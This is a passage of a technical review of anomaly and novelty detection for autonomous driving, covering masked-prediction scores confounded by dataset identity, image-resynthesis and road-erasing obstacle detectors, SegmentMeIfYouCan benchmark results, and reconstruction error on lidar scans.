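Pavuluri and colleagues trained the predictor on unlabelled nuScenes clips. In the first test, on 32 clips worth reviewing and 32 routine ones, the method reached an average precision of 0.89, against a chance level of 0.50. But all the routine clips came from nuScenes, while 22 of the 32 clips worth reviewing came from two other driving datasets, Waymo and BDD100K, which differ from nuScenes in camera, resolution and colour.

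The same trained predictor then ranked 83 clips from nuScenes alone, 20 of which were worth reviewing. Its average precision was 0.29, compared with a chance level of 0.24. That small margin mostly comes from the shortness of the list, because a random ranking of 83 clips with 20 positives has an average precision of about 0.28.

### A dataset detector

The novelty score separated Waymo and BDD100K clips from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 0.965. It averaged 0.103 on the Waymo and BDD100K clips and 0.027 on the nuScenes clips. This sensitivity came from training, since the AUROC was only 0.45 when Pavuluri and colleagues removed the predictor and instead measured how far masking moved the embedding.

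Recognising the dataset is enough to explain the first result. A detector that ranked the 22 outside clips first and shuffled the other 42 would need no information about driving, yet its average precision would be about 0.90, almost exactly what the trained predictor achieved.

This also helps explain the contrast with the cross-dataset tests on rain. Both kinds of frame in those tests came from the new dataset, so sensitivity to the dataset could only interfere with detecting rain. In the clip test, the same sensitivity put most of the right clips at the top. The same detector could therefore look useless in one test and excellent in the other while responding to the same thing.

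To test whether the embeddings held any useful information, Pavuluri and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier as a supervised probe on 437 human-labelled nuScenes clips. None came from the same scenes as the 83 test clips. They also tried a density score that needs no training and flags clips whose embeddings are far from their nearest neighbours.

| Method | Average precision, 83 clips | AUROC, 83 clips | Worth reviewing in top ten, 83 clips | AUROC, 437 clips |
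|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 0.288 | 0.533 | 3 | 0.624 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.302 | 0.629 | 2 | 0.636 |
| Supervised probe | 0.499 | 0.663 | 6 | 0.662 |

(The probe's result on the 437 clips comes from repeatedly training it on some scenes and testing it on others.)

The probe's average precision of 0.50 shows that the embeddings contain information about which clips deserve review. Its advantage is mainly at the top of the list, where a reviewer would start. Over the whole list, its AUROC is only slightly above that of the nearest-neighbour score. Masked prediction did somewhat better than chance on the larger set of 437 clips, so its chance-level result on the 83 clips may not be typical of the method.

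More training didn't help. A predictor with random, untrained weights had an average precision of 0.301 on the 83 clips, while the trained versions ranged from 0.256 to 0.288, and the one trained on about five times as much data reached 0.280. Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that dataset-wide properties such as colour are easiest for the predictor to learn because they appear in every clip and learning them reliably lowers the training loss, while rare events contribute very little to that loss.

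The paper draws only limited conclusions from this result. The experiment covered one frozen encoder, one kind of predictor and one way of masking, on a small set of clips labelled by two people. It also averaged each clip into a single embedding, which can dilute a brief or small event much as a whole-frame score dilutes a box on the road. The experiment doesn't rule out masked prediction in general, and a version that predicts future frames might do better.

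### Keeping the dataset out of the answer

Pavuluri and colleagues propose taking both ordinary and unusual clips from every dataset in the test, so that knowing which dataset a clip came from doesn't help identify it as unusual. They also recommend reporting a supervised probe, which shows whether a weak result is due to the score or to missing information. They could not run the balanced test themselves because they had no labels for ordinary and unusual clips within Waymo and BDD100K.

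The same confusion can arise on a smaller scale within a single dataset. In their nuImages test, Ramakrishna and colleagues took the familiar frames from one sequence of 30 images and the unfamiliar ones from one sequence of 70, on a similar stretch of road. The unfamiliar sequence lacked either pedestrians or traffic. With only one sequence of each kind, any other difference between the two could have raised the score, including sun glare and trees, which the researchers mention as a difficulty.

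Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the problem for detectors that use the features of image classifiers. Unlike reconstruction detectors, these detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a linear detector had an AUROC of 0.945 when its training examples came from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test images, and 0.747 when that whole dataset was kept out of training. A simple score that used no unfamiliar images for training reached 0.808, so the linear detector did better only when it was trained on images from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test.

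In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) modelled the features that large pretrained vision networks extract from Cityscapes street scenes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, most of their monitors flagged almost every image from the Indian Driving Dataset. The networks that did best overall missed at least 34% of the rainy images in ACDC, a dataset whose clear-weather images were among the training data. Keser and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results on the Indian dataset to new objects and new conditions appearing together, but a different camera could just as easily have contributed. Still, the monitors don't depend entirely on a change of dataset, because the same networks missed as few as 4% of ACDC's snowy images.

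Even when videos come from the same source, other differences between them can change the score. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used computer-generated videos of a ball that either stops in mid-fall or keeps falling, above a solid platform or above a gap. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the gap. V-JEPA 2's own prediction error was higher on average for stopping in both cases, so it tracked the ball's motion, not whether the event was possible. A threshold set on separate videos flagged about 69% of the possible events. Testing only the gap videos would have made the model look good at detecting impossible events.

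A change of dataset can be worth detecting, because unfamiliar surroundings can make a driving model fail. Keser and colleagues took a scene-labelling network trained on Cityscapes, ran it on the Indian Driving Dataset, and ranked the images by how familiar their features were. The network's mean intersection over union, a measure of overlap between predicted and true labels, was 43.6% on the full set and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. All these images came from the same dataset, so the monitor had picked up differences between scenes that affected the network's accuracy.

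## Rebuilding the image from a label map to find road obstacles

A segmentation network gives every pixel in a camera image a label from a fixed list, such as road, car or vegetation. The list has no entry for a lost crate, so the network gives it a wrong label. Image resynthesis uses this mistake. A second network generates a new street scene from the labels alone, and wherever a label was wrong, the new scene should look different from the photograph.

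Lis and colleagues turned to resynthesis in 2019 because they had found that autoencoders copied obstacles along with everything else. The generator in resynthesis receives only a label for each pixel. These labels keep the layout of the scene but contain no colour or texture, so the generator cannot copy an obstacle's appearance.

### Following a crate through the pipeline

Suppose a wooden crate lies in the lane and a dark car stands at the kerb. The segmentation network labels the car correctly but labels the crate as road, as happened to the small objects in one of the examples from Lis and colleagues. The generator, called pix2pixHD, has learned from Cityscapes to turn label maps into realistic street scenes, and it puts asphalt where the crate was. It also draws a car at the kerb, but it has no information about the car's colour and makes it light. With invented brightness values, the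 differences might be:

| Part of the scene | Label | Photograph | Generated image | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | Road | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| Crate | Road | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.0625 |
| Dark car | Car | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.2025 |

The crate has 25 times the error of the asphalt, but the harmless car has more than three times the error of the crate, so a threshold on this error map would flag the car first.

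Lis and colleagues therefore replaced the subtraction with a discrepancy network that learns which differences matter. A pretrained image-recognition network extracts features from the photograph and the generated image at several resolutions, and a smaller network processes the label map. The discrepancy network combines these outputs with the correlation between the two images' features at each point, and gives every pixel an anomaly score. Features should be similar for a dark car and a light car but different for a crate and bare asphalt.

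### Training on swapped labels

Training the discrepancy network requires examples of wrong labels, but not of unfamiliar objects. Lis and colleagues took Cityscapes images with correct label maps, gave randomly chosen objects the label of another known class, and generated new images from the altered maps. For example, a pedestrian labeled as a traffic sign looks more like a sign in the generated image. The network then learned to mark the pixels whose labels had changed.

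This training alters only foreground objects, which could have taught the network to flag every person and car. In the paper's examples, however, it flagged people whom one segmentation network had mislabelled, but not the people in the same picture when another network labelled them correctly.

The system was tested on Lost and Found and on Road Anomaly, a new set of 60 web images of animals, rocks, lost tyres and similar objects on or near roads. It had a higher AUROC than two measures of the segmentation network's uncertainty and a patch autoencoder trained on road texture. A version that compared the photograph with only the labels, without the generated image, was less accurate but still competitive.

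Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, restate the AUROCs as 0.82 on Lost and Found and 0.83 on Road Anomaly. Scoring only the road in Lost and Found gave 0.93. When they rebuilt the system with newer segmentation and generation networks, the AUROC rose to 0.93 on Lost and Found, 0.86 on Road Anomaly and 0.99 on only the road in Lost and Found.

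Such figures make the method look better than it is because obstacle pixels are rare. On the Fishyscapes benchmark's relabelled selection of Lost and Found images, the rebuilt system had an average precision of only 0.057. This is far above the roughly 0.003 expected from guessing, but most of the pixels it ranked as suspicious were harmless.

### When the wrong label causes no clear mismatch

An obstacle that resembles a known class can escape detection. In examples from Lis and colleagues, the segmentation network labelled animals as people and a load of hay as vegetation. The discrepancy network missed these obstacles, although the label map still showed that something other than road was there. The discrepancy network also flagged familiar things that looked unusual, including a fence and a dark sky.

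Di Biase and colleagues also point out that a segmentation network sometimes breaks an obstacle into fragments, as when it labels parts of a dog as person, vegetation and terrain. The generator can't make a sensible image from these fragments, so the comparison becomes unreliable. Swapping the labels of whole objects never produces such fragments. It also relies on correct label maps for the rest of the scene, whereas a car has only the segmentation network's imperfect ones.

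Fragmented labels usually come with uncertainty, so their system, SynBoost, gives the discrepancy network more information. One extra map contains the entropy of the label probabilities at each pixel. Another contains

$$D=1-p_1+p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two likeliest labels. If the network gives a pixel of the crate a probability of 0.40 for road and 0.35 for car, $D$ is 0.95. For a pixel of asphalt with 0.98 for road and 0.01 for the next label, it is 0.03. A third map measures the difference between the two images' features. SynBoost also averages all three maps with the discrepancy network's output, using weights chosen by search.

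The researchers also added training examples from the void areas of Cityscapes, which contain objects outside the labelled classes. This loses one advantage of the original method, which did not train on real examples of such objects.

On the private Fishyscapes test images from Lost and Found, SynBoost raised average precision from 0.057 to 0.432. At the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, the false positive rate fell from 48% to 16%. On the validation images, average precision was 0.15 without the void examples or the uncertainty maps. The void examples raised it to 0.39, and the uncertainty maps raised it to 0.58. The final averaging lowered it to 0.55 but cut the false positive rate from 66% to 40%.

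Running several networks in a row takes time. SynBoost needed 1,514 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and segmentation took 1,256 of those. A car may need the segmentation anyway, but the other steps add about a quarter of a second. A lighter version took 175 milliseconds in total, but its average precision on the validation images was 0.36, compared with 0.55 for the full version.

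### Erasing the road

Unfamiliar road surfaces cause a different failure. The generator has learned what asphalt looks like in Cityscapes and produces something similar for every road, so cobbles or gravel can look like anomalies. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* tries to avoid this by taking the texture from the photograph. An inpainting network, which fills in missing parts of images, replaces a square of road using the area around it.

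Each square is 200 pixels wide, inside a region of 400 by 400 pixels. Neighbouring squares overlap by 70%, so they are 60 pixels apart, and any obstacle up to 140 pixels wide and high fits inside at least one. If an obstacle sticks out of the square, the inpainting network can recreate it by continuing the visible part. To limit this, the system averages the overlapping results and gives pixels near the centre of a square the most weight.

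A discrepancy network then compares the filled-in road with the photograph. Lis and colleagues trained it by pasting people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs from the Cityscapes dataset onto the road. They also added noise and blur to the training images so that rough surfaces would cause fewer false alarms.

They tested the method on Road Obstacles, their own collection of images with more varied surfaces than Lost and Found. In daylight, its average precision was 0.847, compared with 0.345 for the 2019 resynthesis system. In 55 frames of snowfall, the figures were 0.553 and 0.192.

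An experiment in the same paper casts doubt on how much the rebuilt image contributes. The researchers retrained the discrepancy network with different comparison images and measured average precision:

| Comparison image | Road Obstacles, daylight | Fishyscapes, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Road filled in from its surroundings | 0.847 | 0.870 |
| A second copy of the photograph | 0.819 | 0.848 |
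| Image generated from labels | 0.699 | 0.756 |

The discrepancy network lost only two or three points when it was given two copies of the same photograph and had nothing to compare. It had evidently learned to recognise objects on a road directly. It did worse with an image generated from labels than with no reconstruction at all. When the researchers kept the filled-in road but replaced the network with plain pixel differences, the average precision on Road Obstacles was only 0.153.

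The method searches only the area that a segmentation network identifies as drivable. On the Fishyscapes test images, that area left out so many obstacle pixels that reaching 95% detection required flagging 99% of the road. When the method used the true road area instead, the false positive rate was 1%. The paper argues that the missed obstacles are harmless because a car won't drive outside the area it has identified as road. This is reasonable if the path planner uses exactly the same area, but a planner that fills small gaps in it could send the car into an obstacle.

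### Rebuilding only the road

JSR-Net, a detector that Vojir and colleagues built in 2021, compresses the internal features of an existing segmentation network to four channels and decodes them into an image, without using a label map or an image generator. It adds only a small module to a network that the car may already run.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the road and poor reconstruction of everything else. If $e$ is the structural difference between the photograph and the reconstruction around a pixel, from 0 for a perfect match to 1, the loss is

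$$\operatorname{mean}_{\text{road}}\max(0,e-\xi)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{elsewhere}}\max(0,1-e-\xi)$$

with a small tolerance $\xi$ of 0.001. An error of 0.1 costs 0.099 on the road but 0.899 on a building. (The printed formula has the structural similarity index in place of $e$. That index is high for a good match, so used as it stands it would reward the opposite of what the paper describes.)

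Two small final layers combine the error map with the segmentation network's scores for the 19 Cityscapes classes. The researchers trained the whole module on images with up to ten random shapes pasted onto each road, some in a plain colour and some cut from elsewhere in the image.

They compared JSR-Net with the 2019 system, scoring only the road area. FPR is the false positive rate at 95% detection.

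| Dataset | Resynthesis: average precision | FPR | JSR-Net: average precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.629 | 43.1% | 0.780 | 4.1% |
| Road Anomaly | 0.764 | 48.1% | 0.944 | 9.2% |
| Road Obstacles | 0.592 | 5.5% | 0.840 | 0.4% |
| Fishyscapes selection of Lost and Found | 0.667 | 3.1% | 0.783 | 4.0% |

Resynthesis has a false positive rate of 43% on Lost and Found but 3% on a subset of its images. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Lost and Found counts children and bicycles as obstacles, but a segmentation network trained on street scenes labels them correctly, so resynthesis is unlikely to flag them. When Chan and colleagues removed images with people and bicycles, the rate was 8.8%. JSR-Net instead learns to separate road from everything else, so it treats a child on the road as an anomaly.

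Reconstruction seems more useful here than in the erasing experiment. Averaged over the four datasets, the segmentation network alone had an average precision of 0.319, the reconstruction error alone 0.622, and the full system 0.829. But the full system reached 0.791 even without the part of the loss that penalizes poor reconstruction of the road. Without the pasted shapes, it fell to 0.609, so training on artificial obstacles mattered far more than that part of the loss.

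JSR-Net's lead over the erasing method is also uncertain. Vojir and colleagues quote average precisions of 0.759 on Road Obstacles and 0.810 on Fishyscapes for the erasing method, but that method's current paper gives 0.847 and 0.870. JSR-Net scored between 0.739 and 0.840 on Road Obstacles, depending on which trained copy of the segmentation network it used. It raised false alarms on long cracks and lane markings, and it did worse on images that were heavily compressed or taken through dirty windows.

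### Results on public benchmarks

The area a test scores can change a result more than the choice of method. Resynthesis had an average precision of 0.051 on the 100 Fishyscapes validation images from Lost and Found when Chan and colleagues scored the whole scene, and 0.644 in the erasing paper, which scored only the road. The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark makes comparison easier by fixing the area and keeping the correct labels private. Its anomaly track has 100 images with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, and its obstacle track has 327 images scored only on the road.

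In the benchmark's first results, from 2021, a method called maximised entropy clearly beat every reconstruction method. It retrains the segmentation network on extra images of unfamiliar objects so that the network spreads its probability over many labels when one appears. Chan and colleagues also counted whole obstacles instead of pixels. When a detection had to overlap an obstacle by about half, resynthesis missed 334 of 388 obstacles and marked 773 false regions, while maximised entropy missed 177 obstacles and marked 158 false regions.

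The gap has since widened. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its detector with ten methods published from 2022 onwards, none of which scores an image by rebuilding it. The next table combines the paper's figures for two of these methods, UNO and MultiShiftSeg, with the 2021 results.

| Method | Rebuilds the image | Anomaly track: average precision | FPR | Obstacle track: average precision | FPR |
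|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis | Yes | 0.523 | 25.9% | 0.372 | 4.7% |
| Erasing | Yes | – | – | 0.526 | 47.1% |
| SynBoost | Yes | 0.564 | 61.9% | 0.703 | 3.1% |
| Maximised entropy | No | 0.855 | 15.0% | 0.851 | 0.8% |
| UNO | No | 0.963 | 2.0% | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg | No | 0.919 | 4.9% | 0.953 | 0.07% |
| LARAD | No | 0.966 | 2.5% | 0.906 | 0.07% |

Many newer detectors use segmentation networks that propose about a hundred masks, each covering one region and carrying class probabilities. A pixel is suspicious if no known-class mask covers it with high confidence. LARAD builds on this idea by scoring each pixel as 1 minus the probability of its most likely class. A small extra branch then outlines the anomalies in the suspicious areas.

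Mu and colleagues trained this branch partly on more than 6,000 Cityscapes images in which they had moved roadside objects, such as bins, into the lane. The objects' texture is familiar and only their position is wrong. The training images for the 2020 erasing method were made in much the same way, so this part of the earlier work has lasted better than the reconstruction.

LARAD is less reliable on very small obstacles. Its average precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found was 0.778, compared with 0.936 for PixOOD, another of the ten methods. But PixOOD reached only 0.689 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, so no single detector is best on every benchmark.

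The 2019 system could still claim the advantage of needing no examples of anomalies. That advantage has mostly gone too. Maskomaly, which only reinterprets the masks of an ordinary segmentation network, reached an average precision of 0.934 on the anomaly track without retraining. (Its designers did choose four of the network's masks because they tended to respond to anomalies, so they must have looked at some.)

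*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) extends Maskomaly by looking for gaps in the area labelled as road. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each gap with descriptions of ordinary things such as cars and pedestrians, and discards any gap that matches. In the erasing paper, gaps in the road alone gave an average precision of 0.134 on Road Obstacles, so the idea needed better segmentation and a filter of this kind. Yan and Elger describe reconstruction methods as effective but computationally demanding and less suitable for real-time use.

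### Reducing the error map to one flag

All these methods produce a map of suspicious pixels, but a simple safety monitor may need only a yes or no for each frame. Averaging the map into one score would weaken the signal from a small obstacle, because it covers few pixels. Flagging the frame whenever any pixel exceeds the threshold would let a single noisy pixel cause a false alarm.

In the benchmark's obstacle track, the road covers about 810,000 pixels of a 1920-by-1080 image, and the average obstacle covers about 2,100. At 95% detection, resynthesis wrongly flags 4.7% of the road, or about 38,000 pixels per image, the area of 18 average obstacles. LARAD wrongly flags 0.07%, or about 570 pixels per image. Unless those pixels are concentrated in a few images, an alarm triggered by a single flagged pixel would be on almost all the time. With the full map, software can discard isolated pixels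 and tiny regions, and the benchmark ignores predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on this track.

A single score for the whole image works well when the whole label map is wrong. Lis and colleagues also tested resynthesis on adversarial attacks, which change an image almost invisibly to make the segmentation network mislabel the entire scene. The generated image then looks nothing like the photograph. Measuring how much the edges and outlines differed across the whole frame was enough to detect the attacks, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00.

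The driving software also needs an obstacle's position. A traffic cone is normal at the roadside but dangerous in the lane, and a car can't steer around an object it hasn't located. Position also helps confirm a detection over time because an anomaly in one frame will probably appear in the next ones too, as *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* points out. With only a flag per frame, software can't distinguish one crate that stays in the lane from a series of false detections in different places.

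## Reconstruction error on lidar scans

A lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses, so a reconstruction error on a lidar scan is a distance in metres rather than a difference in brightness. A dark car and a light car of the same shape give nearly the same distances, which removes most of the harmless colour differences that caused problems for image resynthesis. But some pulses never return, and an autoencoder can make very large errors around ordinary objects.

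### From laser pulses to a range image

A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers aimed at different heights, and each sweeps out a ring of points as the sensor turns. To make a range image, software gives each laser a row and each direction a column, then stores the distance to the first surface hit. An ordinary image autoencoder can process this grid. Caccia, van Hoof and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Modeling of LiDAR Data*, trained an early VAE on such grids.

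Kumar, Sahoo and colleagues (2021) give typical data sizes in *DSLR*. Their 64-laser sensor returns about 130,000 points per turn. They divide the circle into 512 directions, which gives a grid of 64 by 512 cells with about four points in each, and store the average position of those points. They drop 24 of the 64 rows because the most distant points are the noisiest. The autoencoder compresses the remaining 20,480 cells to 160 numbers and is trained to minimize squared error. It takes 11 milliseconds per scan on a desktop graphics card, while the lidar takes 100 milliseconds to complete a turn.

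Kumar and colleagues built DSLR for mapping, not for novelty detection. In a second training stage, the encoder learns to replace moving vehicles with the background behind them, so subtracting DSLR's output from the input would flag ordinary traffic. The rows that Kumar and colleagues drop would also matter to a safety monitor, because a distant obstacle first appears there.

### Errors that cameras don't have

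In a range image, neighbouring cells can differ by tens of metres. Suppose a car is 10 metres away and the wall behind it is 30. If the autoencoder places the car's edge one cell too far to the left, that cell is wrong by 20 metres and has a squared error of 400.

A real hazard, such as a box 50 cm wide and 30 cm high on the road 20 metres ahead, can produce much less error. If the lidar is mounted at 1.8 metres, a pulse that hits the top of the box would otherwise have reached the road at 24 metres, so no cell changes by more than 4 metres even if the autoencoder removes the box completely. With 512 columns and lasers 0.4 degrees apart, the box fills about four cells. Their squared errors add up to at most 64, less than a sixth of the error from the one misplaced cell at the car's edge.

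Such edge errors are common. *HALS* (2022), a method for increasing the resolution of lidar scans, attributes blurred object boundaries to convolutional layers, and *Fast LiDAR Data Generation with Rectified Flows* (2024) reports that VAEs often produce blurry scans. Blur between the car and the wall puts points in mid-air. The lidar VAE in *HelloWorld* (2026) is trained with extra losses that penalise these floating points and misplaced edges. These losses should also help a novelty detector by lowering the errors on normal scans.

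Missing returns are a separate problem. A pulse may go into the sky, bounce off a shiny surface or come back too weak to register. If the software stores these cells as zero and the network fills in a smooth wall at 30 metres, each one has a squared error of 900. With 5% of cells missing, they add 45 to the average squared error. A VAE on a farm robot in *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (2020) had an average error of 0.388 metres per point. An error of that size in every cell would add only about 0.15.

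Nakashima and Kurazume (2021), in *Learning to Drop Points for LiDAR Scan Synthesis*, found that missing points make lidar data hard for generative models to learn, and trained their model to represent the dropouts separately from the shape of the scene. *HelloWorld* does something similar with an extra channel that records whether each cell had a return. A detector can then average over the valid cells only:

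$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\sum_k m_k\left(d_k-\hat{d}_k\right)^2}{\sum_k m_k}$$

Here $d_k$ and $\hat{d}_k$ are the measured and reconstructed distances, and $m_k$ is 1 if the pulse came back and 0 if it didn't. Excluding missing returns removes the noise they cause, but it also hides some of the effect of heavy rain or smoke, which can stop many pulses from coming back. A monitor meant to detect bad weather should therefore also score the pattern of missing returns.

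Distant objects also get few points. With 512 columns, neighbouring columns are 61 cm apart at 50 metres, so the box might fill a single column or fall partly between two. *HALS* found that distances are larger and more varied in the upper rows of range images from three datasets. Squared errors from those rows can therefore dominate a whole-frame score unless engineers scale each row separately.

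### Chamfer distance

Some networks work directly on the list of points. The points have no fixed order, so the software can't subtract the first reconstructed point from the first real one. It usually computes the Chamfer distance, which matches every point to the nearest point in the other set:

$$\mathrm{CD}(X,R)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{p\in X}\min_{q\in R}\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{q\in R}\min_{p\in X}\lVert q-p\rVert^2$$

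$X$ is the scan, $R$ is the reconstruction, and $|X|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of points in them. Some papers leave out the squares.

Suppose a scan has three points along a line, two on a wall at 0 and 1 metres and one on a post at 4 metres. The reconstruction omits the post and has points at 0, 1 and 1. From scan to reconstruction, the squared distances are 0, 0 and 9, with an average of 3. From reconstruction to scan, they are all 0. The Chamfer distance is the sum of the two averages, 3 + 0 = 3. The second average would be above zero if the reconstruction instead included a post that was not in the scan.

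Chamfer distance ignores how many points are in each place. If a scan has points at 0, 0 and 1 metres along a line and its reconstruction has points at 0, 1 and 1 metres, the Chamfer distance between them is zero. The earth mover's distance, which matches each point in the scan to a different point in the reconstruction, is a third of a metre here, but it takes more computation. Both distances average over all the points, so they dilute the error from a small obstacle, as a whole-frame score does.

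### Autoencoders tested on single objects

In *Toward Unsupervised 3D Point Cloud Anomaly Detection using Variational Autoencoder*, Masuda, Hachiuma and colleagues (2023) used Chamfer distance as a novelty score. Their data were single objects from ShapeNet, a collection of computer-made 3D models, rather than lidar scans. They took seven classes, sampled 2,048 points from each object, and treated one class at a time as the anomaly. The variational autoencoder compressed each object to a distribution over 512 numbers.

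AUROC averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.931 for chairs to 0.382 for rifles. The VAE reconstructed rifles accurately even when they were the unfamiliar class. A rifle is long and thin, so its points probably lie close together, and even a rough reconstruction would leave only short distances to the original points. This would be a geometric version of the complexity bias found in plain images.

Masuda and colleagues also compared scores, using a version of the VAE that outputs 2,048 points. The Chamfer distance had an average AUROC of 0.741, the earth mover's distance 0.669 and the KL divergence of the code 0.621. Adding the KL divergence to the Chamfer distance improved the results for chairs and tables but lowered the average to 0.700.

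In *LiLa-Net*, Resino, Pérez and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on real traffic. They recorded 4,955 scans around a technology park in Madrid, removed the ground, and randomly sampled a fixed number of points from each scan, usually 2,048. They scaled every scan so that its furthest point was at distance 1 from the centre. The autoencoder compresses each scan into a code of 1,024 numbers.

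The Chamfer distance was 0.00016 with 2,048 points and 0.000046 with 20,000. For a scan that reaches 50 metres from its centre, these values correspond to typical errors of about 45 and 24 cm. Some of the improvement comes from density alone, because the nearest point in a denser scan is closer even if the reconstruction is no better.

LiLa-Net rebuilt aeroplanes, sofas, beds, bathtubs and printers from ShapeNet in fine detail without further training. Resino and colleagues show this with pictures and give no error figures. They present it as a strength, which it is for a network meant to compress scans, but it would be a serious fault in a novelty detector, because the network might reconstruct a sofa on the road as accurately as a parked car.

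One of Resino and colleagues' experiments suggests how this can happen. They replaced the code with random numbers and tried different skip connections. With a connection only from the first encoder layer to the last decoder layer, the Chamfer distance was just 0.00029, so the network could rebuild scans almost without using the code. With a connection only at the innermost layer, the distance rose to 0.21. They chose the innermost connection for this reason, but it still carries features of the individual points past the code.

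### Scoring whole scans for rain, smoke and faults

A single score for the whole scan suits bad weather and faulty sensors, which affect large parts of the scan. Zhang and colleagues used one such score in their work on rain, as described in a survey by Bogdoll and colleagues. It measures how far a scan's code lies from a learned centre, without reconstructing the scan. On simulated data, its rank correlation with rain intensity reached 0.82.

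Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, used reconstruction error on a ground robot in tunnels filled with artificial smoke. Their autoencoder reconstructs 12 numbers that summarise each scan and the robot's state, rather than the scan itself. These include the number of points, their density, the brightness of the echoes and the disagreement between position estimates from lidar and radar. This avoids the problems of reconstructing edges and missing returns, but a small obstacle would barely change the summary.

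The autoencoder, an LSTM, processes 100 scans at a time, or about 20 seconds of data. The alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of the errors on a smoke-free run. When the average of the last 50 errors exceeds this threshold, the robot switches from lidar to radar for navigation.

In one smoky run, the robot switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data stopped. The position estimate from lidar alone was off by about 18 kilometres. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the six features that describe the number and density of points, the robot switched 47 seconds later. They don't report when the smoke first made the lidar unreliable, so the 52 seconds don't measure how quickly the monitor reacted.

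The study has four runs, two with smoke and two without. One of the smoke-free runs supplied the training data, so only one separate run shows that the monitor raises no alarm in clear air. The autoencoder also can't detect when the lidar stops sending data, because the error isn't updated without a new scan. A timer handles this case by switching to radar when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

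A monitor may not need training at all. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) scores a scan by whether neighbouring pulses measure similar distances. Real surfaces give runs of similar distances, while raindrops and electrical interference scatter them. For the $N$ points in a small part of the scan, the measure is

$$I=\frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_{ij}(r_i-\bar{r})(r_j-\bar{r})}{\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar{r})^2}$$

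where $r_i$ is the distance to point $i$, $\bar{r}$ the average distance, $w_{ij}$ a weight that shrinks with the square of the angle between two pulses, and $W$ the sum of the weights.

Four neighbouring pulses that measure 10, 10, 30 and 30 metres, as at the edge of a car, have an $I$ of 0.11. The same distances in the order 10, 30, 10, 30 have the same variance but an $I$ of −0.72. The measure can therefore distinguish a sharp edge, which an autoencoder would have trouble reconstructing, from scattered readings. The paper also suggests equal weights, but these make $I$ equal to $-1/(N-1)$ whatever the distances are, so only the angle-based weights are useful. The full score multiplies $I$ by a factor that grows when the echoes are unusually weak, and averages the result over the scan.

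The researchers tested the score on 230 hours of recordings from trucks on public roads. About 16,000 scans that scored below −0.4 had visible noise, mainly from rain, fog and dust, and about 250 did not, so more than 98% of the flagged scans were flagged correctly. Nearly all the false alarms came from power lines, vegetation and vehicles passing close by. The researchers inspected only low-scoring scans, so the number of noisy scans the score missed is unknown.

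The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The paper gives a total of 828,000 scans, of which every tenth was scored, but 230 hours at ten scans a second is 8.3 million. The 250 false alarms amount to one every five and a half minutes if the total was 828,000, or one every 55 minutes if it was 8.3 million. The longer interval seems more likely, because the shorter one would mean that 19% of the scored scans were noisy, rather than about 2%, when it was raining or foggy for only 7% of the hours.

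These results cover far more driving than the tunnel study, so reconstruction has yet to show an advantage for whole scans. Other methods can also locate the damage within a scan without reconstructing it. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) flags individual points affected by weather, and *Quantifying point cloud realism through adversarially learned latent representations* (2021) picked out a region where researchers had added noise.

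### Finding unexpected objects within a scan

Detectors for lost cargo and similar objects give each point its own score. Faulkner, Haub and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Outliers in a Haystack*, tested whether reconstruction helps such detectors. Their autoencoder learns from scenes without anomalies and rebuilds each point's position relative to a small surrounding cube, because an error that is tiny relative to a 100-metre scene would still be too large to be useful. A second network learns to recognise anomalies from the differences between the scan and the reconstruction. The anomalies it trains on are familiar objects cut into eight pieces and twisted like a Rubik's cube.

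One class, "other vehicle", was hidden from the training data of SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled street scans. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the paper's own detector, Mamba AD, and for an older one, REAL, both trained on the twisted objects.

| Detector | No reconstruction | Autoencoder trained on whole scenes | Autoencoder trained on objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
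| Mamba AD | 0.122 | 0.254 | 0.375 |
| REAL | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

On the first dataset, adding reconstruction tripled Mamba AD's score but made REAL's much worse. On a second dataset, recorded from the air over rural areas, it helped both detectors, raising Mamba AD from 0.181 to 0.346 on unseen classes and REAL from 0.014 to 0.023. Faulkner and colleagues simply added the differences between the original and reconstructed scans to REAL's inputs, and they suggest that a better way of combining them might work.

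### Structure in the residuals

In *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (November 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues combined a reconstruction branch with a branch that uses class predictions. They argue that the size of the error at each point is too ambiguous outdoors, because normal variation can produce large errors and an unusual combination of features can produce a small one. A single number per point also doesn't show whether the error persists from scan to scan or fits its surroundings.

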